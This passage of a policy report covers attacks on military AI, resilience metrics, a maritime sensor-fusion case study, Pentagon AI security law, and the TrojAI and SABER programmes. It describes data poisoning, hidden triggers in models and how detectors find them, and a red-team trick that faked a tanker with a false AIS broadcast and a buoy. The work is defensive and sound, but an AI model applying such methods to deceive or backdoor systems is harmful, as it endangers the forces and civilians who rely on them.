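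Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside leading AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access to major new models before their public release, during which it would quickly adapt them for military use. The value of this head start depends on how quickly the armed forces can adapt the models. If exclusive access lasts three months, rivals need another six to imitate the model after its release, and the Pentagon takes a year to put it into service, the lead will be gone before any unit benefits. Exclusive access would also delay the model's release to allies and companies that need it for defence.

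### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A negotiated limit could in principle remove a danger without either side having to defeat the other's software. After a US-China summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026).

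The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer considered an AI's advice before approving it.

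Probasco and colleagues think binding agreements are unlikely but hope that talks could produce norms and minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. A direct line for incidents is a more modest step that could be useful sooner. If a faulty or misled system reported an attack that wasn't happening, officials could call the other side before acting. But they would have to believe the answer, which is harder if each side is learning to deceive the other's systems.

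### RAND Europe's menu

*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these options into one plan. Britain's defence and foreign ministries commissioned the study from RAND Europe, which interviewed 54 officials and experts. The researchers had only a month and present the result as a starting point. It lists possible measures but doesn't estimate what each would cost or achieve.

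The menu has five parts:

- **Understand the opponent.** Intelligence services would study how each opponent uses AI and what limits it. The study found some evidence that countries overstate their rivals' progress while being painfully aware of their own delays.
- **Restrict access.** Governments would protect training data, control exports of essential hardware, prevent theft and keep skilled people. They might also look for hidden computing centres through their use of electricity.
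- **Degrade systems in use.** Options include sabotage, poisoned training data, electronic warfare and physical attack. It may be enough to make a commander distrust the AI without damaging it.
- **Compete with exports.** Allies would offer other countries an alternative to Chinese or Russian military AI, along with training and help with democratic oversight.
- **Influence behaviour.** Governments would combine threats with incentives and talk even to hostile states about shared dangers, such as accidental nuclear escalation.

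Black and colleagues also want governments to help shape international rules. They cite a count of more than 50 active international AI initiatives, too many for most diplomats to follow. They recommend starting with easier issues, voluntary commitments or small groups of countries, and suggest studying how AI might eventually help verify agreements.

The available measures can work against one another. A government that secretly poisons an opponent's training data will find it harder to persuade that opponent to trust an incident hotline, and chip controls may make Beijing less willing to talk. Black and colleagues call for one coordinated campaign because different ministries, companies and allies control different measures. Coordination won't remove these conflicts, but it would force someone to decide which measure matters more before an intelligence agency and a foreign ministry undo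 each other's work.

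## Resilience and how to test it

Opponents can attack allied AI in much the same ways as allies can attack theirs, and some of those attacks will succeed. A resilient force can continue its mission, perhaps at a reduced level, and then recover. Kott and Linkov, two US Army scientists, apply this idea to military computers in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021). They assume that an attacker will eventually get in, so they focus on how well a system recovers.

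### Robust, secure or redundant, but not resilient

A brigade can have a robust AI system without being resilient. Suppose its tank recogniser works well despite nets, snow and smoke, but the brigade has disbanded its human spotters. If an opponent finds a pattern that defeats the recogniser, the brigade can't find tanks until engineers retrain the model.

Security means keeping attackers out, while resilience means recovering from attacks that succeed. A headquarters could isolate its network and check every login but still lose all its records to one infected memory stick because nobody made backups. A system can also be resilient even when its security fails. Kott and Linkov note how quickly TrickBot, a criminal network of hijacked computers, recovered after defenders tried to dismantle it in 2020.

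Redundancy means having spares. Two identical servers protect a headquarters if one overheats, but a malicious update will disable both. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) describes the same problem in civilian 5G networks. A standby copy works well against an isolated hardware fault but badly against an attack on the management software that all the copies share.

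Engineers don't all use "robustness" and "resilience" the same way. *Resilient-By-Design* (2024), a paper on wireless networks, defines robustness as the ability to continue operating in the face of challenges, which covers part of what Kott and Linkov call resilience. A ministry that orders a "robust" system should therefore specify what the supplier has to demonstrate.

### Measuring resilience

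Kott and Linkov suggest a simple starting point:

*R* = *A* / (*F* × *T*)

Here *F* is normal performance, *T* is the length of the mission and *A* is the area under the curve of actual performance. *R* is therefore average performance as a share of normal. To focus on the attack, testers can measure only the period from its start to recovery.

Two hypothetical air-surveillance systems each normally track 100 aircraft. System A withstands an attack for six hours, drops to 20 aircraft for twelve hours, then climbs steadily back to 100 over another six. System B immediately drops to 40 aircraft, stays there for two hours and climbs back to 100 over the next four. Over 24 hours, the area under A's graph of aircraft tracked over time is 6 × 100 + 12 × 20 + 6 × 60 = 1,200 aircraft-hours out of a possible 2,400, or 50%.

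| Period measured | System A (fails late, recovers slowly) | System B (dips early, recovers fast) |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | 100% | 60% |
| First 24 hours | 50% | 90% |
| First 48 hours | 75% | 95% |
| From attack to each system's own recovery | 50% | 60% |

B performs much better than A over a full day, but A performs better over the first six hours. If each system is measured only until it recovers, the gap between them shrinks to ten points, because this leaves out 18 hours in which B performs well. Testers should therefore match the measurement period to the length of the mission and use the same period for both systems. If the opponent's air raid will last six hours, A is the better choice.

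*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes software that marks where a system's performance falls and recovers, so that analysts need not draw these boundaries by hand. The software was trained on 365 simulated disruptions to wireless networks, in which one to three of four transmitters failed. Its resilience scores were off by less than 1% on average for other wireless simulations, and by 1.65 to 9.56% for a simulated airport in bad weather, a setting it had not been trained on. An attack on AI may be harder to mark, because an intruder who alters a model can leave its performance normal for weeks.

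*6G Resilience* (2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, points out that very different failures can also earn the same score. A system that tracks 50 of 100 aircraft all day scores 50%. So does one that tracks none for twelve hours and all 100 for the next twelve, but an air base could be destroyed during the first twelve hours. Testers should report the lowest level of performance and the time spent below the mission's minimum, as well as the average.

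Testers also have to choose how to define performance. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) recommends measuring progress on the mission instead of technical functions such as transaction speed. An attack that slows a server but delays no decision has done little harm. The paper also suggests plotting performance against the attacker's effort instead of time, since otherwise a system that has faced only weak attacks will look resilient. This is sensible but hard to do, because there is no common unit for comparing the effort behind different attacks, such as a week of hacking and the use of inflatable tanks as decoys.

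The US Army's research laboratory has tried to separate the strength of the defence from that of the attack. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, model a supply vehicle with malware on its internal network. In their simplest version, performance *F* changes at the rate

*B* × (*N* − *F*) − *M* × *F*

where *N* is normal performance, *M* the strength of the malware and *B* the strength of everything that resists it. *B* includes physical features as well as software. A good cooling system, for example, slows overheating even if the malware falsifies the temperature readings.

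Performance settles where the two terms balance, at *N* × *B* / (*M* + *B*). If *M* is 0.2 per minute and *B* is 0.6, the vehicle settles at 75% of normal. Without any defence, it would fall to about 14% after ten minutes. With the same defence against malware twice as strong, it would settle at 60%. Fitting the curve to test data gives separate estimates of *M* and *B*, which an average can't provide. Treating *M* and *B* as constant is a simplification, and the team also built versions in which attacks and repairs happen at random times.

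### Design measures and what they cost

Varied sensors and models make it harder for one trick to defeat the whole system. They also add weight, power use and maintenance, and engineers have to train and test each model. Farooq and Zhu list cost and energy use as drawbacks of extensive redundancy even in civilian networks, which don't have the weight limits of an aircraft.

**Checks between data sources** compare, for example, a ship's radio broadcast with its radar echo. They take computing time, and they can lead operators to dismiss a genuine report that comes from only one sensor.

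**Detectors for strange inputs** warn operators when a picture is unlike the training data, so that they don't rely on a confident but meaningless score. False alarms are a common problem, according to Farooq and Zhu. If a brigade collects 20,000 pictures a day and the detector flags 1% of the ordinary ones, analysts will have about 200 false alarms to check, which takes almost seven hours at two minutes each. Raising the threshold for a warning saves time but lets more of the opponent's deceptive pictures through.

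**Fallback modes** let a system do less instead of failing completely. A decision-support system might stop ranking targets and show only a map of confirmed reports. A drone that can't identify its target might fly home. Engineers have to build and test each mode, and an opponent may try to trigger it deliberately, for example by putting strange patterns on the ground as a cheap way to send drones home.

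**Manual procedures** are the last fallback. When ransomware hit a large American health company in 2020, its staff had to handle data by hand for a long time. A headquarters can work by hand too, with paper maps and voice reports, but only if its staff have practised recently. Every day of practice takes a day from other training, and the headquarters has to keep enough people for the slower method.

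**Human override** is more useful under attack than in ordinary use. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. An operator who corrects half of the wrong ones but overrules 5% of the right ones fixes 50 and spoils 45, a net gain of only 5. If an attack leaves only 600 right, the same operator, at the same rates, fixes 200 and spoils 30, a net gain of 170. The operator needs time, authority and a source of information that the attacker hasn't corrupted. A unit that tests override only in peacetime conditions may wrongly conclude that override is useless.

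Kott and Linkov point out that a missile defence system may have only seconds to recover from an attack, and that a vehicle keeping radio silence can't ask distant experts for help. They conclude that such systems need onboard software that repairs them automatically.

**Rapid retraining** restores performance after an opponent finds a weakness. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a mismatch in timescales: governments buy military hardware over decades, while AI models may need updates within days or hours. Approval can take much longer than the retraining. In the US armed forces it routinely takes three to six months or more, against a target of 30 days for new models, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy lieutenant for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium.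 Rapid retraining is also risky, because an opponent who knows that allied engineers retrain on last week's pictures can manipulate what those pictures show.

Adding defences doesn't always make a system more resilient. Kott and Linkov warn that each added mechanism gives attackers another target and may interfere with the other mechanisms. The US Army faces this problem with Project Griffin, a plan for AI agents that defend its networks automatically. An Army official said, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). Kott and Linkov propose measuring resilience with and without each defence.

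### A case study at sea

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) did this for checks between data sources. They collected data off Plymouth with *Bauza*, an uncrewed boat, on several days between 2022 and 2024. The boat had a camera, a radar and a receiver for ships' AIS broadcasts. A separate recognition model processed each source and gave every object it found a confidence score between 0 and 1.

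The researchers then added three checks:

- whether the other sources also show the object;
- whether the positions agree, after software converts the radar position into a position in the camera's view;
- whether details such as the ship's reported length fit the size of the radar echo.

Each check raises or lowers an object's score by a fixed amount. If the amount is 0.3, an object that starts at 0.7, fails two checks and passes one ends at 0.4. The system keeps suspicious objects and shows the new score to a remote operator, who decides what to do.

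Red-teaming led to the size check. Testers found they could fool a simpler version by broadcasting a false AIS report of an oil tanker and placing a buoy at the reported position to produce a radar echo. Comparing sizes exposes the trick, because a buoy's echo is far too small for a tanker.

The table gives the average error in the confidence scores, where 0 is perfect. For an object that doesn't exist, the error is the confidence the system gives it.

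| Test | Without the checks | With the checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.38 | 0.25 | Not tested |
| Altered images | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.33 (image compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera's model | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.43 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 | Not tested |

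Walter and colleagues highlight reductions in squared error of up to 35% for altered images and up to 100% for patches and false contacts. These are best cases, and squared error gives large errors more weight. The reduction was only 20% with three false contacts and 29% with five. The checks work almost perfectly when false information appears in one source and nothing supports it, but several false contacts may support one another.

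JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked better against altered images than the checks did. Walter and colleagues object that it can also erase small, distant boats, and that attackers can design images to survive it. Both points are fair, but engineers could use compression and the checks together, as the paper suggests.

The boat's computer also needed 0.28 seconds per picture instead of 0.10, so it processed fewer than four pictures a second, down from about ten. That is tolerable for slow ships but not for a drone about to hit the boat. The software was not yet optimised, so some of the delay could disappear.

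The tests were narrower than a navy would need. Every attack was meant to make nonexistent objects appear. Walter and colleagues didn't test jamming, attempts to hide a real vessel, or a flood of contacts meant to overload the computer. A missing AIS broadcast is also a weaker clue in a war that a contact is fake, because an enemy boat will probably keep its transmitter off. A check that lowers the boat's score for this could make a real attacker look like a false alarm. A navy would have to adjust the checks so that a radar echo without a broadcast raises concern instead of lowering it.

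### When several safeguards fail together

All three of *Bauza*'s recognition models were from the YOLOv8 family. They were trained on different kinds of data, but models with a common origin may share weaknesses, which can remove most of the benefit of having three.

Suppose each of three sensors misses an attacker 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Now suppose a fifth of each sensor's failures come from a flaw in a model that all three share. With *p* as the failure rate and *s* as the shared fraction, the chance that all three fail is about

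*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)³

which gives 0.02 + 0.0005, or about 2%. That is some 20 times the original figure, although each sensor on its own is exactly as good as before.

Adding a fourth sensor with the same model barely helps, cutting the chance from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the shared fraction cuts it to about 1.1%. Spending on a different model will therefore usually help more than buying another copy.

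The same calculation applies to allies. If an attack drone has to cross the air defences of three countries that use unrelated recognition models, and each misses 10% of drones, about one drone in 1,000 gets past all three. If the countries buy the same model and a fifth of each country's misses come from a flaw in it, about 20 in 1,000 get past. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that drones trigger the flaw only by chance. An opponent who discovers the flaw will exploit it with every drone, against all three countries at once.

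AI systems bought from different companies may still share weaknesses. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon made agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. These eight suppliers don't provide eight independent systems, because some of them sell chips or computing services that others use. Models from different companies may also have learned from the same public data. Buyers should count the different models, data collections and data centres they depend on, rather than the contracts they have signed.

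Sharing a model lets allies pool training images, exchange results easily and install the same fix everywhere. A reasonable compromise is to share data and a main model but keep a different model, perhaps older or simpler, to check it. The allies would have to pay for a second supplier and for testing both models.

Fast warnings matter more when many users share a weakness. The Senate bill that Vincent describes would cover AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the Pentagon about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and about important vulnerabilities within seven days. Other countries that use the same models would still need the US government to pass the warnings on.

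### Red teams, jamming and opponents with AI

A red team can find a weakness, as the tanker trick shows, but red teaming alone doesn't measure resilience. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be around 10%, even if the attempts were a fair sample of what the opponent might do. Kott and Linkov would prefer tests closer to those engineers use on metal, in which they bend a sample repeatedly under a known load until it breaks. For AI, testers would set a representative task, apply attacks of increasing strength, record performance throughout and repeat the trial.

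Kott and Linkov also list signs that such a test is working. Repeated trials should give similar results, and so should similar missions. The score should rise with stronger defences and fall with stronger attacks. If a supposedly better defence lowers the score, either the test is faulty or the defence has introduced a new weakness, and testers need to find out which.

Tabletop exercises are a poor substitute for experiments. The US Army's laboratory tried one with an imaginary vehicle before building equipment for repeatable cyberattacks on a test vehicle. The exercise produced some useful data, but not enough and without enough detail, according to *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023).

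Trials also need to include jamming and deception. Daniels recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training data, and teaching troops to trust it only as much as its performance justifies. AI companies helped fund his work, although this recommendation would make their products harder to sell. Sofia and colleagues want tests under attack and trials of jam-resistant links to begin in Germany by 2027, followed by an open benchmark for robustness. Their institute hopes to do some of the work. They acknowledge that much of the relevant technology has been proven in cars and factories but not against an enemy.

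A good trial includes a run without AI. Suppose a unit searches for 100 hidden vehicles. With AI and no interference, it finds 80. Under jamming and deception, it finds 40 with AI and 50 with human analysts alone. The commander should then switch to the analysts when the attack starts. Without the manual run, testers would know that the attack had halved performance, but not that the unit would do better with the software off.

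Testers need roughly 390 vehicles in each condition to distinguish a 40% detection rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, and more if the vehicles in one trial share weather and terrain. Few armies can afford field trials that large. Testers can instead run most of the trials in simulation and use a smaller number of field trials to check that the simulation is realistic.

An opposing force in an exercise can adapt when the defenders do, unlike a simulated decoy. It should have its own image-search software, drones that steer themselves and, for rehearsing deception, a model similar to the allied one. It should also be able to change its methods between rounds, because a defence that works only on the first day is of little use. Umpires need to record both what the software reported and where every vehicle was, which the account of China's Zhurihe exercise leaves out.

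During exercises, some units should lose their AI halfway through without warning. That is the only way to learn whether staff notice, how long they take to switch to manual methods and how well they perform without it. Current US incentives don't quite encourage this. Courtney notes that under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memorandum, which puts speed first, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI risk a funding review. An exercise can meet that requirement without anyone attacking the AI.

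### Section 1512 and the gap in assurance

The US Congress has required the Pentagon to deal with at least part of the problem through *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a section of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy has to cover an AI system's whole life, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and provide for staff training in finding weaknesses specific to AI.

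The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. In the report, it had to identify gaps, assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including foreign models, recommend improvements, and state what further money or legal powers it needed.

It is harder to establish what the Pentagon delivered. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. Section 1512 doesn't require publication, so Congress may have received the report without the public seeing it. The same uncertainty applies to an AI steering committee that the act required by 1 April. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by the end of June of whether the Pentagon had set it up, but noted that the Pentagon had no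 duty to announce it.

It is also unclear whether staff will be trained to find flaws in AI, as section 1512 requires. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a senior official discussed plans in November to make AI a basic part of cybersecurity training, but staff who learn to use AI don't necessarily learn to find flaws in it.

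The section's list of threats is also more useful against hackers than against decoys. It includes harmful code in model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and attacks through suppliers, but not evasion. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add painted or inflatable targets, but an office that works through the list item by item might never test for them.

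According to Courtney, an AI model could pass the Pentagon's operational tests, including tests with unfamiliar inputs, and still be easy to fool deliberately. This is possible because the Pentagon's test manual and the security rules in the defence act are separate. The manual calls for an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for particular uses. Courtney says neither the manual nor the act requires red-teaming as a phase of model testing, and he wants every AI programme to pass a red-team test before it can proceed.

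The three services also set their own standards of evidence. If the Air Force certifies software that predicts engine faults and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy starts certification from scratch and doesn't have to read the Air Force's results. Courtney proposes three tiers of review: 72 hours of automatic checks for office software, a 15-day review for uses such as intelligence analysis and maintenance, and a full joint assessment for weapons and targeting.

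This would save time, but a second team may find a flaw that the first one missed. If every service accepts the same certificate, one mistake by the testers can affect all of them, which is the common-cause problem again. An intelligence tool that feeds a targeting system should also get the stricter assessment, because a planted report could pass through it into the targeting system.

Courtney's proposed "bill of materials" would list a system's training data, borrowed models, software and red-team results. Allies could then see whether two apparently different products contain the same base model before relying on one to check the other. Courtney acknowledges that his paper gives one officer's views and doesn't estimate what the proposals would cost.

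The act's later deadlines give the Pentagon until June 2027 to complete a common framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so the requirement might not cover a targeting tool used by 50 specialists.

### Is hardening worth the delay?

Critics can reasonably object that all this slows deployment and makes equipment heavier and more expensive. A force that waits for a perfectly tested system may have to fight without one. Congress accepted part of this argument in section 1513 of the same act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of new requirements for contractors against the drawbacks of slowing AI down before it imposes them. The administration has also shown that it wants fewer rules. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended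 the next phase of its cybersecurity certification for contractors, the programme on which Congress wanted it to build the AI requirements.

Whether hardening a system is worthwhile depends on how often an opponent attacks it. Suppose an ordinary system performs at 90% without interference and 30% under attack. A hardened version is slower and performs at only 80% without interference, but at 60% under attack. If the system is under attack for a fraction *q* of the time, the averages are 90 − 60*q* and 80 − 20*q*, so the hardened version is better once *q* exceeds 25%. A recogniser at the front will almost certainly be attacked that often, but software that schedules truck repairs at home may never be.

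The added weight also matters less for a force than for a single machine. A small attack drone may not be able to carry three sensors, but a unit can give some drones ordinary cameras and others thermal cameras, and load different models on each group. One trick then defeats only part of the attack, and no drone carries the weight of extra sensors. However, supply and training become more complicated.

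Some resilience measures make early deployment easier. A commander can accept an imperfect model sooner if the staff can work without it, it can't fire weapons on its own, and engineers can replace it within days. Manual drills, backups and a spare older model cost little compared with new sensors, so it makes sense to start with them. Militaries should wait longer to deploy weapons that choose their own targets, because a fallback can't undo a bad strike even if it restores the mission.

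## What research would need to cover

In 2017 the Pentagon set up a team to bring machine learning into its operations, but gave it no explicit mandate to find out how an enemy might deceive the software. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) called this a lost opportunity and asked for a research agenda on the technology's weaknesses. Several programmes have started since then, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the AI's inner workings.

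Eight questions about military AI remain largely open. Each needs a test that researchers agree on in advance. Otherwise, a programme can report progress for years without anyone knowing whether it has succeeded.

### Judging the opponent's AI

The first question is how well outsiders can estimate what an opponent's AI can do. Procurement notices and wreckage show what an opponent wants or has built, but rarely how well it works. Researchers can't check their estimates against the PLA's test results, so they would need to practise on an allied system whose test results another team already holds. The estimating team would get only what an outsider could collect, such as contract notices, a damaged module and a few videos. It would then have to commit to estimates such as "there is a 70% chance that this system finds more than half of the camouflaged vehicles".

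Forecasters score such statements with (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A method would count as an answer if it scored well below 0.25 over perhaps 100 statements about several systems. It should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that the opponent's software is as good as the best model anyone can download. The practice would be imperfect, because the PLA hides different things than an allied army does and may plant false evidence.

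A second question is how much AI adds to an opponent's strength. The images stored on a Russian drone show that it could search for targets, but not whether a human pilot would have hit more of them. To answer the question, researchers would need to estimate the difference in results between the same force with and without AI, and give a margin of error.

### From laboratory to field

Studies would need to test how reliably researchers can predict which attacks and defences will work outside the laboratory. The accuracy of predictions varied widely in Woo and Lee's car tests. For roof patches filmed from about 40 m, simulation came within eight percentage points of every real result. For strips laid around the car, it predicted a cut of 86% in the detector's confidence, but the real cuts were 57% and 25%. The simulated and real cuts were measured slightly differently, because outdoors the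 researchers had to compare averages instead of matched pictures, but that hardly explains a gap as large as 61 points.

More elaborate simulation didn't help either. Woo and Lee designed some patches using simulated rain, snow and fog, and these worked slightly worse than the others even in tests with simulated weather.

Defences need field tests too. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a training method for models that detect objects in aerial images. A printed patch on a real car cut an undefended model's detection confidence to 0.01, while the ARMOR model's stayed at 0.75. The evidence is thinner for fast-moving vehicles. Driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous, so the researchers used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. The ARMOR model still resisted the patches, but it was less confident than the ordinary models when the toy cars carried no patch.

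A good answer would be a set of predictions written before a field trial, covering vehicles, places and weather not used to develop the method. Researchers might require nine out of ten predictions to be within ten points of the result. Woo and Lee's simulation would meet that standard for roof patches from 40 m, but not for strips or for the erratic roof-patch results from 60 m.

### Telling an attack from a fault

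A recogniser that normally misses 10% of vehicles might miss 8 of the 20 in one sector on the morning of an assault. If misses are independent, chance alone would produce a result that bad about once in 2,400 mornings, so something has probably changed. The change may only be fresh snow. Engineers could test this by parking their own vehicle in the same snow. If the software finds it, the weather is a less likely explanation.

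Some failures involve both an attack and a fault in the model. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers in AI models. It found that models nobody had tampered with often develop similar weaknesses. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, because most pictures of cows include it. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), these "natural" trojans caused false alarms in trojan detectors, and an opponent could exploit them like planted ones.

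Researchers could run a blind trial to test methods of distinguishing attacks on military AI systems from ordinary faults. Investigators would receive the records of 100 failures, some caused by a red team and the rest by faults, and have one hour to label each "attack", "fault" or "don't know". The researchers would count missed attacks separately from faults blamed on the opponent. Blaming the opponent for a fault could be the worse mistake in a crisis, because a government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

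### Operators who know they may be deceived

A warning about deception can make operators reject good advice as well as bad. Suppose that without a warning they accept 95% of the software's correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones, and that with a warning they accept 80% and 60%, respectively. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, the warning leads them to reject 20 more wrong ones but also 135 more correct ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the warning helps only when more than 43% of recommendations are wrong.

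These percentages are invented, and research would need to find the real ones. Experimenters would give some operators no warning, some a general warning and some a specific one, such as "the enemy is using heated decoys". They would then measure how each warning changed operators' acceptance of correct and of wrong advice, and how long the change lasted. A specific warning may do less harm to trust in the rest of the system, but somebody has to identify the trick first.

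The opponent in these experiments has to be unpredictable. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that officers who get used to how an exercise works may learn to succeed in that scenario instead of learning to deal with a thinking opponent. They suggest using AI to generate more varied opponents, since good human red teams need many experienced staff.

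### AI against AI at machine speed

Two automated systems can drive each other into a crisis even if each is reasonable by itself. In a simple model, side A's software responds to every rise in side B's alert level with a rise 1.2 times as large, and B's software responds to A's rises with rises 0.9 times as large. Each full exchange then multiplies the rises by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so they double after nine exchanges, or a minute and a half if each exchange takes ten seconds. If B's figure is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the product is 0.96 and the rises shrink with each exchange.

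Civilian researchers face a similar problem with AI agents that interact. The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes the stability of such groups among ten principles for managing agents. It acknowledges that work on groups of agents is less mature than that on some of the other principles. The problem could already affect armed forces. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that month, with OpenAI's help.

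To study how opposing military AI systems might escalate a conflict, two teams could build their systems separately and connect them in a simulation. The research would succeed if it let researchers predict which new pairs of systems would escalate and how many seconds a person would have to intervene. Researchers will never know an opponent's exact settings, so the most useful finding would be a range of settings for allied systems that stays stable against most plausible opponents.

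### How long recovery takes

Armies need to know how long a unit takes to recover from an attack on its AI, counting from the first wrong output rather than from the moment somebody notices. An average is misleading if it leaves out units that have not recovered when a trial ends. If 14 of 20 units in a 48-hour trial recover after 20 hours on average and the other six have not recovered by the end, the true average for all 20 is at least 28 hours. Researchers should instead report how long it took half the units to recover, and what share had not recovered by the end.

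Researchers also have to decide when to stop timing a unit's recovery. Reese and colleagues report that engineers can reduce the effect of a hidden trigger but can't be certain they have removed it. A unit might therefore count as recovered once it can do its job again, with a replacement model or by hand, even if engineers are still examining the old model. Trials would need to use attacks that units don't expect, and the results would need to hold for units and attacks outside the original trial.

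### Sharing defences without sharing secrets

Allies could test each other's defences in much the same way as TrojAI tested its competitors' detectors. The competing teams submitted their detection software in sealed packages, and the test team ran it on models the competitors had never seen. Similarly, one ally could run another's detector on a secret targeting model and send back only a score. The exchange could benefit both, since, in TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team. But thousands of scores can reveal a lot about a hidden model, so the ally running the tests would have to limit the number of attempts.

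Sharing a defence works if it makes the ally that receives it measurably harder to attack, and if a red team that has seen everything the allies exchanged is no better at attacking the ally that supplied it. Kunertova recommends that NATO deter opponents partly by keeping its sensitive AI opaque to them. That is sensible, but allies who also can't see inside a system may have little reason to trust it.

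### What the main programmes have done

DARPA's first large programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and has since finished. It aimed for defences that would hold against many kinds of attack, including unfamiliar ones. It produced useful public tools, such as Armory, a testbed for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary scenes. It didn't settle how well such attacks would work in war, and DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the security risks of battlefield AI in operation as "largely unknown".

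IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing triggers as well as detecting them. The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is quick but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

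The detectors did well, but not consistently. The standard score was the chance that a detector rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of these detectors scored about 0.5. This is a small sample, and in another round less reliable triggers barely affected the scores. Still, a patient attacker might accept a trigger that works only sometimes if it is harder to find. Reese and colleagues also list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents as gaps, and these are now the models armed forces most want to use.

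SABER, which DARPA presented to bidders in March 2025, moves the testing outdoors. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a 24-month plan for a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. The team is to spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and nine months attacking a drone, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine of each. Bastian, who managed the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information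 about its targets and will have to deal with several sensors at once. Both conditions are directly relevant to whether laboratory results carry over.

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

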